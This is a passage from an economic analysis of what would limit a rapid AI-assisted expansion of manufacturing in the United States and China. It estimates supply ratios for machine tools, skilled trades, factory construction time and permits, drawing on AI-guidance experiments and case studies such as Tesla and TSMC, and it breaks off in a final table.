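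The study suggests that shortages of precision parts are most likely where today's market is small, because a new use can multiply demand within a year or two. Expanding existing industries raises demand less. The reference case might need 25% more of many precision parts, and reducer makers already expect to grow faster than that. The greater danger is that a country starts making robots on a large scale while it is equipping new factories, because both would compete for the same grinders and ball screws.

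### What AI could add to existing machines

Reliable measurements of what AI does for machine shops are scarce. Most published figures come from companies that sell the software and describe a few chosen parts or customers, so they are poor evidence about a whole country. The likely gains depend on why a machine isn't producing good parts at any given moment:

good output = machines × hours × share of hours spent cutting × cutting speed × share of parts that pass inspection

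AI could save the most programming time in shops that make small batches, where a programmer may spend a day preparing and checking the instructions for a part that takes an hour to cut. If AI did this in minutes, a shop could accept many more jobs, provided its machines had been waiting for programs. Toolmakers would benefit because they make many different parts in small numbers. A car factory that makes the same part a million times would gain almost nothing.

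Better scheduling could keep machines from standing idle while workers look for material, tools or the next job. Suppose a machine cuts metal for 50% of the hours a shop is open, and AI raises that to 55%. It would make 10% more parts. Reducing rejects from 4% to 2% would add another 2%. With 10% more working hours, the combined gain would be

1.10 × 1.10 × (98 ÷ 96) = 1.235

or 23.5%, nearly the whole rise in the reference case without any extra machines. All these percentages are invented, but they show that several small improvements could do as much as a very large increase in machine purchases.

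Fewer rejects would matter more for expensive parts. If an aircraft part fails final inspection after 40 hours of machining, the shop loses all 40 hours. AI that detected a worn cutter in the first hour could save the other 39.

Cutting speed would be harder to improve, because faster cutting heats the tool, wears it out sooner, and can make the machine vibrate. AI can look for better settings, but someone has to test them on real metal. Many shops already use good settings for the parts they make most often.

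### Supply ratios

The table counts extra output from existing machines as supply. The American estimates assume that current annual purchases of €11.1 billion replace 5% of the stock, which implies a stock worth about €220 billion. China's stock is probably still growing, so the cautious estimate assumes that current purchases already expand it by 2% a year after replacement, and the favourable one assumes 4%.

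| | US, cautious | US, favourable | China, cautious | China, favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra purchases, average over three years (€ billion a year) | 3 | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Growth in the stock of machines after three years | 4% | 11% | 10% | 26% |
| Extra output per machine | 5% | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Total rise in machining capacity | 9% | 27% | 16% | 38% |
| Supply ratio | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

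Under the favourable estimate for the United States, the country would need about a sixth of all the machines now made outside China. It could probably get that many only by paying more than other buyers, removing tariffs and helping its own toolmakers expand. The favourable estimate for China assumes that its toolmakers raise output by an average of 30% and that the country keeps half of the machines it now exports. China gets less extra output per machine because many of its factories probably already run longer hours.

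The midpoint ratios are about 0.7 for the United States and 1.1 for China. The American ratio depends more on how much idle time factories can remove than on forecasts of toolmakers' output. If existing machines produced no more than they do now, the favourable American ratio would fall from 1.1 to 0.4.

If China lost all its machine tool imports, its midpoint would fall to about 0.9. The shortage would be concentrated in aerospace and other high-precision work, where it would be far worse than average. The United States could still buy advanced machines from its allies, but other buyers could too. Orders for Japanese machining centres with five or more axes had already risen 28% in 2025.

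## Skilled trades and what AI guidance can add

Running machine tools for longer takes more workers, and a new factory needs electricians and pipefitters before it can run any machines. These trades take months or years to learn. AI guidance could help by making skilled workers more productive, or by letting beginners do some of the work that now needs an expert.

### How many workers a buildout needs

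Construction of Micron's planned memory-chip complex near Syracuse, New York, will employ about 3,000 people by 2027, according to *Micron Project Expected to Reach 3,000 Construction Workers* (2026) from SMACNA, an association of sheet metal contractors. Micron expects a peak of about 4,200 workers on site each day, lasting around six months, according to the construction data company ConstructConnect. If a quarter of those workers are electricians, a fifth pipefitters or plumbers, and 5% welders, the site will need 1,050 electricians, 840 pipefitters or plumbers, and 210 welders at once.

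CHIPS for America's *Micron Community Impact Report* (2024) puts Micron's investment at about $100 billion over two decades, or $5 billion a year. A workforce of 3,000 is therefore 600 workers for each $1 billion of yearly spending. An ordinary factory probably needs more workers per dollar, because much of a chip plant's budget buys machines that arrive finished. The estimates below use 1,200 workers per $1 billion.

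American manufacturers had about $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022, according to official figures used by Forethought. If longer hours at existing plants provided half of the reference case's 25% rise, manufacturers would need 12.5% more capital. Adding it over three years would cost $225 billion a year and employ about 270,000 construction workers. The table assumes the same mix of trades as above, and that running the factories takes 25% more skilled workers than manufacturing now employs.

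| Trade | To build the factories | To run them | Total as a share of the trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | 68,000 | 12,000 | 10% |
| Pipefitters and plumbers | 54,000 | few | 11% |
| Welders | 14,000 | 67,000 | 18% |
| Machinists and toolmakers | few | 86,000 | 25% |

The construction figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two, since they rest on one project and an assumed mix of trades. The need for welders and machinists depends less on those figures, because most of it comes from running factories. Micron's complex also needs more people to run than to build, with over 9,000 permanent jobs planned.

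### Whether American trades are already short of workers

The figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational profiles *Electricians*, *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters*, *Welders, Cutters, Solderers, and Brazers* and *Machinists and Tool and Die Makers*. Newer job numbers for welders come from O*NET OnLine's *California Employment Trends*, which also gives national data.

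| | Jobs | Openings a year | Usual training | Median pay, May 2024 | Median pay, May 2025 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | 821,000 | 72,700 | 4–5 years | $62,350 | $63,190 | 1.3% |
| Pipefitters and plumbers | 504,500 | about 43,000 | 4–5 years | $62,970 | – | – |
| Welders | 437,700 | 40,300 | technical course, then months on the job | $51,000 | $53,750 | 5.4% |
| Machinists and toolmakers | 344,900 | 30,400 | often several years | $57,700 | $59,620 | 3.3% |
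| All occupations | – | – | – | $49,500 | $50,980 | 3.0% |

The openings are projections of how many new workers each trade will need, mostly to replace those who leave. For electricians, only about 7,600 of the 72,700 openings come from growth. Registered apprenticeships produce perhaps 10,000 to 15,000 electricians a year, far fewer than the 72,700 needed, and fewer than half of apprentices finish. Contractors fill many of the other jobs through their own training programmes or by promoting helpers.

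In recent household surveys, electricians, pipefitters and welders each had a median age of about 40, slightly below the median for all American workers. Machinists were older, with a median age in the mid-40s.

Trade associations describe severe shortages. Associated Builders and Contractors, which represents construction companies, estimated that the industry needed 439,000 additional workers in 2025. Yet construction had only around 200,000 to 300,000 vacancies for much of that year, and employment barely grew. The American Welding Society claims that the United States needs about 82,500 new welding workers a year, roughly twice the official projection for welders. The society counts more occupations, but it also sells training and certification. SEMI, the chip industry's association, reports that chip plants and data centres are competing for the same electricians, pipefitters and welders.

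Pay data only partly support these claims. Electricians' pay rose less than half as fast as other people's and didn't keep up with inflation, though it should have risen faster than other people's if electricians were scarce everywhere. Welders' pay rose quickly, which could reflect a shortage. But the number of welders fell by about 4% between the 2024 and 2025 figures, so factories may instead have cut their lowest-paid welding jobs.

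The pay data could miss a recent or local shortage. They leave out overtime, which large projects use heavily, and combine three years of surveys. New apprentices also pull the median down. So chip plants and data centres may be short of experienced electricians even though the country as a whole isn't.

### China's builders and factory workers

China's housing slump has pushed millions of workers out of construction. The National Bureau of Statistics' surveys of rural migrant workers imply that about 56 million worked in construction in 2021 and 43 million in 2024. Even if China needed ten times as many construction workers as the American estimate, it would need 2.7 million, about a fifth of the 13 million who left.

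Many of those 13 million wouldn't be suitable. A worker who poured concrete for apartment blocks can help build a factory but can't wire it. Nearly a third of all migrant workers are over 50, and some have retired or found other jobs. Still, China should have plenty of people for general construction work, which would leave its electricians and pipe welders free for the harder jobs.

A shortage of skilled factory workers is more likely. The labour ministry's lists of the 100 scarcest occupations have repeatedly included welders and lathe operators. In 2016 the government forecast that ten important manufacturing industries would be short of nearly 30 million workers by 2025. That forecast helped justify more vocational training, and industrial output kept growing despite the predicted shortage. Migrant workers' average pay rose by only about 4% in 2024, which doesn't suggest a severe general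 shortage either.

China's vocational schools have about 35 million students and produce roughly 10 million graduates a year. Many of these graduates go into services, and young people often avoid factory work even when they can't find anything else. Higher pay would attract some of them, but replacing a toolmaker with 30 years of experience would take longer.

### Forethought's tenfold estimate

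Forethought's estimate that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold comes from multiplying three gains. Better workers provide a factor of about 2, better-run organisations 3, and more manual workers 2. The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to 10.

The first factor rests partly on pay. American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, and within single firms the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. But pay also varies with location and experience, and faster hands don't help when a machine sets the pace or a crew is waiting for parts. If a share h of the time a job takes depends on the worker's speed, and AI multiplies that speed by s, then

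gain in output = 1 ÷ (1 − h + h/s)

With h at 0.5 and s at 2, output rises by a third instead of doubling.

For organisations, Forethought compares top firms with average ones and finds a threefold gap. Some of that gap probably comes from better machines and more valuable products, which AI advice can't supply quickly. The economist Chad Syverson found that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top makes about twice as much as one near the bottom from the same inputs. A plant in the middle might therefore gain about 40% by matching one near the top. The first two factors also overlap, because well-run firms hire and train better workers.

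The third factor depends on AI taking over office work and many former office workers moving to manual jobs. They could staff extra shifts, so a factory that now closes in the evening could make more. The new workers would need training, though, and doubling the factory's output would still take twice the materials and electricity.

The three gains multiply fully only if machines and materials expand too. One common formula for output with a fixed stock of machines is

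output = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

where A is how well firms are run, K is machines and buildings, and L is labour adjusted for skill. If L rises fourfold and K stays the same, output rises only 2.3 times. A 40% improvement in A brings the total to 3.2. Even this is generous for the first few years, because the formula lets labour replace machines fairly easily. With fixed materials the gain would be much smaller. A workshop that already turns 90% of its steel into products could make at most 11% more from the same steel.

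The reference case needs far less than a tenfold rise, though. If AI helped every electrician get 10% more done, the time saved would cover all the work the buildout needs from electricians.

### Experiments with AI guidance

*WeldAR* (Xu, Purnamasari and colleagues, 2026), the most relevant recent experiment, tested a headset inside a welding helmet. The headset tracked the torch and showed the wearer when its speed, angles or distance from the metal were wrong. The 24 participants had no welding training and made real welds. Each person trained with the headset and with videos, in random order, and took a test without help after each.

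The headset improved participants' overall performance, including in the tests without help. The first test gives the clearest comparison because no one had switched methods yet. The 12 people who had used the headset did significantly better than the 12 who had watched videos. They controlled the torch's speed and one of its angles better, but their control of its distance from the metal did not improve significantly. The tests came immediately after training and measured how people moved the torch, not the strength of the welds. Xu and colleagues also had an instructor present for safety. The results show that real-time correction can teach a movement quickly, but not that beginners can do a professional's job.

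The same idea has been tested in larger trials in medical scanning, where a small error in how someone holds the probe can ruin an image. *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography* (Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which eight nurses received half a day of training and some practice. They then scanned the hearts of 240 patients, with AI guidance on how to move the probe, and every scan was good enough for the four main measurements. For a harder measurement, the size of a large vein, 78% of their scans were usable, compared with 98% for experts. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes the software.

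Results have been weaker in other studies. In *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound*, health workers in remote communities got usable images for 72% of one type of view and 55% of another, though they improved with practice. *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Does Not Provide Immediate Benefit for Right Upper Quadrant*, a study of abdominal scans, found no immediate benefit for 14 beginners or 10 more experienced doctors.

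Guidance may help more when the difficulty is knowing what to do next. In *Multi-Camera AR Guidance System for Surgical Instrument Handling and Assembly* (2026), 29 nurses assembled instruments faster with a headset than with a paper manual. The nurses who benefited had used the instruments fewer than four times. In an older assembly experiment, described in *Potential of digital technologies in counteracting long-standing deficits in hemodialysis machine training*, people worked faster from paper but made fewer mistakes with a headset.

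Chatbot advice helped much less with a long, difficult task. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 beginners eight weeks to complete a series of laboratory procedures without human teaching. About 5% of those with chatbots finished the main sequence, compared with 7% of those with only the internet, but the difference was not significant. The chatbot group got somewhat further on average, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Today's models are much better, and an apprentice would have a teacher, but the trial is still a reason not to assume that someone with expert advice can do expert work.

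### What guidance can't easily replace

Some manual skill comes only with practice. *Augmented Reality in Surgical Training*, a review, describes an experiment in which headset instructions reduced mistakes from lack of knowledge by 66% but didn't change the number of mistakes in handling the equipment. With similar instructions, an apprentice electrician might stop connecting the wrong wire long before learning to bend conduit quickly and neatly.

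Factories are also harder places for AI guidance than laboratories. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026) lists noise, gloves, dust, oil, blocked views, unreliable connections and outdated instructions among the conditions that smart glasses must work in. In the welding study, errors in tracking the torch affected about a quarter of the test welds made before the main experiment. Wrong instructions are more dangerous in electrical work than in practice welding, because a mistake about a live cable could kill someone.

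Licensing exists partly to prevent such accidents. Most American states require electricians to pass a test and hold a licence, usually after an apprenticeship with about 2,000 hours of paid work a year. AI could help people pass the test sooner, but they couldn't work alone any sooner unless the state changed its rules. Most welders and machinists don't need a licence, although employers often require welders to hold certificates for particular jobs.

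Changing the rules on supervision could help more than making electricians faster. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an electrician spends 20% of the day supervising one apprentice, who gets half as much done as an electrician. Together they do the work of 1.3 electricians. If AI guidance let the electrician supervise three apprentices in 30% of the day, and each did 60% as much as an electrician, the crew would do the work of 2.5. The gain would disappear if inspectors found enough mistakes. A cautious government could first change the rules for repetitive work on circuits that aren't yet live.

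Much of what experienced workers know isn't written down. Saville (2026), in *The hidden bottleneck holding back American manufacturing isn’t machines — it’s knowledge*, argues that factories are limited by the few people who know how to program a job or work around a machine's quirks, and that AI can capture this expertise. Saville runs a company that sells such software, and the company says hundreds of American factories use it. The argument is plausible for programming, where the knowledge ends up in a file. It is weaker for a mechanic who can hear that a bearing is failing, unless someone has recorded the sound of enough failing bearings.

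### Why robots would come too late

A robot running around the clock works about three times as many hours as a person, so 90,000 robots with the right skills could replace the 270,000 construction workers if they worked as fast as people. Manufacturers already make enough precision parts each year for several times that many robots, but nobody sells a robot that can wire a factory.

Forethought expects AI to automate physical work after office work, partly because data on physical tasks are expensive to collect. It also expects that making the first few million humanoid robots would take years, even after someone builds a perfect one. To help with the reference case, a robot that could wire factories would have to arrive early in the three years. If it went on sale halfway through, manufacturers would need time to produce tens of thousands and builders to test them. By then, electricians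 would have to be well into wiring most of the factories due to open before the deadline.

Simpler robots can help sooner. Car factories have used welding robots for decades, and China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined. These robots work best where the same part arrives in the same position every time, so they can replace some welders and machine operators but few electricians on construction sites.

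### Supply ratios

The table covers skilled factory trades such as welders and machinists. The reference case needs 25% more work from them by the third year.

| Extra work as a share of today's total | US, cautious | US, favourable | China, cautious | China, favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual growth in output per worker | 0% | 3% | 10% | 15% |
| AI guidance, programming and scheduling | 3% | 8% | 3% | 8% |
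| Longer hours | 3% | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| More new workers than usual, and fewer leaving | 5% | 12% | 3% | 8% |
| Total | 11% | 29% | 16% | 33% |
| Supply ratio | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

The favourable American estimate would require over 40% more recruits a year than usual, which is possible because welders and machine operators can become useful within months. Ordinary productivity growth adds more in China, where industrial output has been growing by almost 6% a year with little growth in the workforce. Longer hours add less there because many employees already work nearly 50 hours a week. The allowance for AI is modest because the experiments mostly show beginners learning faster, not experienced workers producing more.

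The ratio for American electricians and pipefitters is similar. They need to do about 10% more work throughout the three years, so new apprentices help less. Longer hours might provide 2–4%, AI guidance 1–4%, and extra trainees and returning workers 1–3%. Delaying homes and offices could add another 3–5%, but data centres and other users might take away 2–3%. That leaves 4–14%, or a ratio of 0.4 to 1.4. China's ratio for construction workers is probably well above 1.

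The midpoints for the factory trades are about 0.8 for the United States and 1 for China. At 0.8, skilled labour would limit the rise in American output to 20%. Some places would run short of skilled workers much sooner, especially where factories and data centres go up in the same region, as shipyards and aircraft plants did on the Pacific coast in 1943.

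## Factory construction time and permits

A new factory takes months or years to open, even with enough workers, because many steps can't start until others have finished. Electricians can't wire a building that has no walls, and nobody can test a machine without power. Beyond a certain point, more money and workers won't speed this up, so time can limit a buildout even when no other input is short.

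### The critical path

A project takes as long as its longest chain of dependent steps, which planners call the critical path. The table covers an imaginary machine-parts factory from site approval to first output. All the numbers are invented, and the last two columns are in months from site approval.

| Step | Has to wait for | Duration (months) | Starts | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed design | Site approval | 4 | 0 | 4 |
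| Air and water permits | Design | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Foundations and shell | Permits | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| Wiring, pipes and ventilation | Shell | 4 | 21 | 25 |
| Delivery of machines | Design | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| Grid connection | Design | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Installation and testing | Wiring, machines and grid connection | 4 | 25 | 29 |
| Trial production | Installation | 3 | 29 | 32 |

The critical path consists of design, permits, building the shell, wiring, installation and trial production. The machines arrive in month 18, seven months before anyone can install them. If the toolmaker delivered them in half the time, they would sit in a warehouse for 14 months and the factory would still open in month 32.

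Cutting the permit time from eight months to three would open the factory five months earlier. Cutting it to zero would save no more than that, because the installers would then be waiting for the grid connection. A long wait for a transformer could stretch the connection to three years, in which case the factory would open in month 47 even with instant permits.

Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* reports typical schedules published by Exyte, a company that builds chip plants. In the United States, permits and design take 14 to 20 months, but construction starts in month 14 and lasts 24 months, so the whole project takes 38 months. Finishing the remaining paperwork in month 17 instead of month 20 would shorten the project only if work on the site was waiting for it.

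In Taiwan, construction starts in month 6 and lasts 13 months. The whole project takes 19 months longer in the United States, with eight of the extra months before construction and 11 during it, so faster permits and design would close less than half of the gap. The comparison is rough because Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* counts Taiwan's 19 months up to handover, while Semiconductor Digest counts the American 38 months until the plant can start production.

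### Build times in the two countries

Denain and Rivière estimate that a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China (six to nine at the fastest) and two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla is the closest comparison because it built similar factories in several countries.

| Tesla factory | Work began | Months to first output | Months to first deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
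| Shanghai, cars | January 2019 | 8–10 | 12 |
| Shanghai, batteries | May 2024 | under 9 | – |
| Texas, cars | July 2020 | about 17 | 21 |
| Berlin, cars | May 2020 | – | 22 |

Reported construction times for Tesla's first Shanghai factory differ because sources use different end points. Denain and Rivière count eight months to trial production, while CleanTechnica's *Tesla Shanghai* (2019) gives ten months until the plant was ready. In Texas, Tesla began building cars in late 2021 but had to wait for the cars' final certification, according to Electrek (2022).

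Construction was about twice as fast in China, though Tesla built the Texas and Berlin plants during the pandemic, and the Texas plant is far larger than the Shanghai one was when it opened. A big American factory can still start production in well under two years, as the Texas plant did. The record Chinese times leave out preparation. According to Chen, in *Tesla's Shanghai Megapack factory goes from groundbreaking to production in 9 months*, Tesla announced the Shanghai battery plant in April 2023, so it took 22 months from announcement to output.

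Tesla began building its Berlin plant under preliminary permits and would have had to remove everything if the authorities had refused the final one, according to Times of Oman's *Tesla's Germany plant almost ready to roll with final permit granted*. Starting early kept the final permit from holding up most of the project, but Tesla still had to wait for it at the end. IndustryWeek's *Tesla Finally Gets Green Light to Start Production in Germany* (2022) reports that courts stopped work in 2020 after complaints about endangered lizards and snakes, and that residents also fought the plant over water. Tesla had planned to open in July 2021 but did not get its final permit until March 2022, after it had already made test cars. Clean Energy Wire attributes the late opening to both construction delays and missing approvals.

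Ordinary American factories take about as long to build as Tesla's Texas plant took to start production. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, manufacturing projects worth at least $10 million that finished in 2021 or 2022 took an average of 17.9 months to build, not counting the time before construction. Those projects were worth only $48.5 million on average.

The gap between the countries is smaller for chip plants. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey 2021) measured the time from the start of construction to the start of production at 635 new plants. In the 2010s it averaged 918 days in the United States, 675 in China and 642 in Taiwan. The American average in the 1990s was 665 days. Lack of practice may explain part of the slowdown, since the number of new American plants fell from 55 in the 1990s to 22 in the 2010s, while China's rose from 14 to 95.

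Timelines vary much more among TSMC's own plants. Its plant in Nanjing, China, produced its first batch within 20 months, according to SemiMedia's *TSMC Nanjing plant announces mass production* (2018). SiliconANGLE's *TSMC begins mass-producing chips at newly opened fab in Japan* (2024) reports that the Kumamoto plant broke ground in April 2022 and began mass production in December 2024, 32 months later. The first Arizona plant took nearly five years.

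Kumamoto is a useful case because Japan isn't known for light regulation. Taipei Times (2024) attributes the fast build to round-the-clock construction by 7,000 workers, high pay, and a government that quickly agreed to cover about half the cost. The town had set land aside in 2018, and Sony, a part-owner with a factory nearby, helped secure permits, water, electricity and engineers.

In Arizona, TSMC couldn't find enough people to install advanced equipment and had disputes with construction unions, according to Fortune (2024). Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, complained that every step needed a permit, the South China Morning Post reported. The comparison with TSMC's plant in Kumamoto, Japan, isn't exact, because that plant makes less advanced chips.

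Later Arizona plants should take closer to two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US*, because TSMC now knows which local contractors to use. The company hasn't confirmed that pace, but it has moved production at the second plant up from 2028 to the second half of 2027, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). If TSMC does build that quickly, much of the original delay came from learning to build in a new place, which many companies would have to do at once in a rapid buildout.

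### What AI could shorten

American manufacturers wait an average of about ten months for approvals, according to the Foundation for American Innovation and National Association of Manufacturers' *America on Hold* (2026). Both organisations campaign for faster permits, and the estimate comes from a survey of the association's members. When asked about delays, 46% blamed the back-and-forth needed to complete an application, 41% blamed agencies' workloads and 32% blamed required studies. AI could plausibly help with the first two by catching gaps before a company applies and by helping officials check the documents. A required study of a protected species may still have to wait for the breeding season.

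Changing the permit itself might save more time. VerWey describes an air permit that let Intel make 150 to 200 changes at an Oregon chip plant without separate approvals, as long as total emissions stayed under an agreed limit. This saved the company hundreds of business days. AI could find better factory layouts every week, but without a permit like this, a company might need approval before using them.

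Design should be one of the easiest stages to speed up. An Exyte executive quoted by Semiconductor Digest said that Taiwanese drawings leave out half the detail that Western ones contain, because the builders already know what to do. AI could produce the missing detail for less experienced crews almost immediately. Exyte also recommends testing a digital model of the plant before construction to find problems early, but it sells this service and hasn't published measurements of the time saved.

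Civil works (ground preparation, foundations and buildings) depend much more on physical labour. A large chip plant takes 30 to 40 million hours of work to build. Building one in 13 months, as in Taiwan, rather than 24, as in the United States, would take about 85% more workers at any one time if the total hours stayed the same. Hiring them would be difficult where electricians are already scarce.

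AI could still help by planning the order of projects. Suppose a region has enough workers to build two factories at the same time in 24 months. If the same workers could build them one after the other in 12 months each, the first would open a year earlier without delaying the second.

AI could help a company join a supplier's queue earlier, though it can't eliminate the queue. Engineers could first choose the machines that take longest to arrive, then design the rest of the building around them. This would save no time in the hypothetical factory, because its machines already arrive early, but it would matter for a plant that needed a special grinder with a two-year wait.

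Installing equipment takes a large part of the schedule in complicated factories. When TSMC broke ground on a plant in southern Taiwan in January 2018, it planned to bring in equipment from early 2019 and reach volume production in early 2020 (TSMC, 2018). About half of the planned time came after the building was ready for equipment. A large chip plant can have 2,000 production tools with about 50 connections each, or 100,000 connections. AI could schedule that work and check it against the design, but people would still have to make the connections. According to Tom's Hardware, they also can't bring in the tools until the temperature, pressure and humidity are stable.

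A new factory can take more than a year after opening to reach full output. Tesla designed the Berlin factory to make 500,000 cars a year, but a year after opening it was making about 5,000 a week, roughly half that rate. AI could find the causes of defects and stoppages faster, though it would need data from the new production line. Production can still start well at a factory that was slow to build. Fortune reported that early production at a chip plant in Arizona had a higher share of usable chips than production at similar plants in Taiwan.

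### Environmental review, lawsuits and local refusal

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires American agencies to study a project's environmental effects if it needs federal land, money or certain permits. Most factories avoid a full review, and only 22% of the manufacturers surveyed for *America on Hold* reported being directly affected by the law. But a full review can take longer than the entire reference case. The National Association of Manufacturers found 57 full reviews of manufacturing projects between 2016 and 2025, which took a mean of 4.1 years and a median of 2.9.

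Lawsuits under NEPA take another 23 months on average. They are a bigger problem for infrastructure than for factories, but a factory with all its own permits could still be waiting for a power line. A full review of a transmission line takes 4.3 years on average, and 31% of transmission projects that go through NEPA end up in court.

Air permits affect many more factories. The Clean Air Act generally forbids companies to start building a large source of pollution before they have a permit, so they can't take the risk that Tesla took in Berlin. In 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency moved to let companies start earlier on parts of a site that don't emit anything. That could shorten projects by several months without weakening the limits on pollution.

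Local voters can stop a project that has met every federal rule. In November 2026, data centres lost 40 of 41 local ballot votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). The votes were in ten states, and voters were worried about energy bills and land use (Betz, 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*). Voters were also angry about pollution (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*).

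These results probably overstate national opposition, because measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised. A company can also build in another town, though statewide restrictions would be harder to avoid. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, notes that Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, had called for a moratorium on data centres until the legislature could pass restrictions.

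Residents might accept factories more readily than data centres because factories usually employ far more people. But factories can also raise demand for power and water, and in the Berlin dispute the promise of 12,000 jobs didn't satisfy everyone. People who dislike AI data centres may also dislike factories run by AI. A planner could offer residents lower electricity bills or a share of the tax revenue, which would probably win more support than improving the permit application.

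### Chinese approvals and the costs of speed

Chinese local governments control the supply of industrial land and compete for factories, so the officials who approve a project often want it to succeed. For Tesla's battery plant in Shanghai, officials designed the entire construction plan and reviewed each step from land acquisition to construction, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla Shanghai Megafactory officially goes into operation* (2025). This is the government's own account of a showcase project, and a small private company probably gets less help.

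Local governments also sell land cheaply to companies they favour. VerWey cites an OECD finding that the chip company Tsinghua Unigroup paid 240 yuan per square metre for a site in Chengdu, when the official average for similar cities was 724.

Speed doesn't seem to make Chinese factories more expensive to build. Tesla said its first Shanghai factory cost 65% less than its Model 3 production system in the United States. But the costs can appear later or fall on other people. Tsinghua Unigroup defaulted on its debts in 2020 despite cheap land and quick approval. Local governments competing for the same industries have also helped create far more solar-panel capacity than manufacturers can use.

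Weak checks can be dangerous. In 2015 an explosion at a chemical warehouse in Tianjin left 173 people dead or missing, and government investigators found that its owner had started building and operating without the necessary approvals. This is evidence about illegal shortcuts, so it doesn't show that properly approved factories are unsafe when built quickly. But a government that rewards speed has to make sure that its inspectors can still refuse approval. Residents in China have fewer ways to object than those in the United States, although street protests have stopped some chemical plants.

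Fast construction can strain a town in any country. In Kumamoto, the influx of workers caused traffic jams and housing shortages, and some people commuted an hour each way. Managers had hired so many people that one worker sometimes arrived to find nothing to do.

### Getting more from existing plants

Running existing factories longer is the quickest way to raise output. American manufacturers use about 76% of their capacity, according to official figures, compared with about 84% in the mid-1990s. Returning to that level would raise output by roughly 10%. Chinese industry also uses about three-quarters of its capacity. Adding a shift takes weeks or months of hiring and training. It may also require a new permit, because some American air permits limit a plant's hours or yearly emissions.

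In the United States, converting an existing plant is faster than building a new one. Denain and Rivière estimate that refitting an American car plant for a new product takes six to ten months, and they give eight to ten months for Ford's plant in Louisville. Conversion saves little time in China, where building a new factory can take only six to nine months.

Converting a working factory often means losing production first. If a factory closes for nine months and then makes 50% more than before, it needs another 18 months to make up the lost output. The best plants to convert are closed or half-empty, or make products the country can do without for a while. Converting a car plant to make robots would help the move to robot factories, but it might not raise total output within three years.

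A company can also expand beside a plant it already owns, where it has staff, roads and often spare power. M4S News reports that an electronics maker in Xiamen, China, built an 800,000-square-foot factory next to its existing campus in four months, but one brief trade report is weak evidence for such a fast build. In the United States, permits can slow even small expansions, and 51% of manufacturers in the *America on Hold* survey listed easier permitting for small upgrades among the changes that would help most.

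### Supply ratios

The table shows estimates of how much of the reference case each country could reach if construction time were the only limit. The estimates assume that companies start building their new factories at an even pace during the first year, and include only factories that reach full output within 36 months.

| | US, cautious | US, favourable | China, cautious | China, favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
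| Permits and design before construction (months) | 10 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Construction and installation (months) | 18 | 17 | 12 | 9 |
| Rise to full output (months) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total (months) | 34 | 28 | 24 | 18 |
| Share of new factories ready in time | 17% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Extra output from existing plants | 6% | 12% | 5% | 10% |
| Extra output from new factories | 3% | 9% | 20% | 15% |
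| Supply ratio | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 or more | 1 or more |

In the cautious American case, construction has to start within the first two months for a factory to be ready in time. New factories are supposed to provide the 19% of extra output that existing plants can't, but only a sixth of them meet the deadline. If construction took two years, none would, and the ratio would fall to about 0.2.

The American midpoint is about 0.6, which would limit the rise in output to 15%. This limit depends heavily on the deadline. With four years instead of three, every new factory in the cautious American case would be ready, and construction time would no longer limit output.

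In China, a machine-tool factory that reached full output in month 18 could equip another factory before the deadline. The United States would have little time to do this, so most of its new factories would depend on equipment from plants already built or under construction when the buildout began.

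## The first limit in the United States and in China

The table shows each country's supply ratios for the reference case, from the cautious estimate to the favourable one. Every range contains some guesswork, and the last column gives the weakest assumption.

| Input | US range | US midpoint | China range | China midpoint | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid equipment | 0–0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6–1.4 (guess) | 1 (guess) | Which buyers manufacturers serve first |
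| Construction time | 0.4–0.8 | 0.6 | 1 or more | above 1 | Extra output from existing plants |
| Electricity generation | 0.3–1.1 | 0.7 | 0.6–1.8 | 1.2 | Growth in other users' demand |
| Machine tools | 0.4–1.1 | 0.7 | 0.6–1.5 | 1.1 | Extra output per existing machine |
| Skilled factory trades | 0.4–1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6–1.3 | 1 | Gains from AI guidance (guess) |
| Electricians and pipefitters | 0.4–1.4 | 0.9 | well above 1 (guess) | above 1 | Workers needed per factory |
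| Copper | 0.8–2.5 | above 1 | 0.3–1.5 | 0.9 | China's share of new mine output |

The ranges for the inputs overlap too much to determine the order of the limits in either the United States or China. Ranked by midpoint, the first limit in the United States is grid equipment, mainly transformers, and the second is construction time. In China, the first is copper and the second is skilled factory trades, with grid equipment about level.

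A rough calculation shows that the rankings are weak. The table gives the chance that each input has the lowest ratio, assuming that each ratio is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range and is independent of the others. The middle column also assumes that American transformer makers fill the same share of every buyer's order, which narrows the grid range to 0.5–0.9.

| Input with the lowest ratio | US | US, transformers shared equally | China |
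|---|---|---|---|
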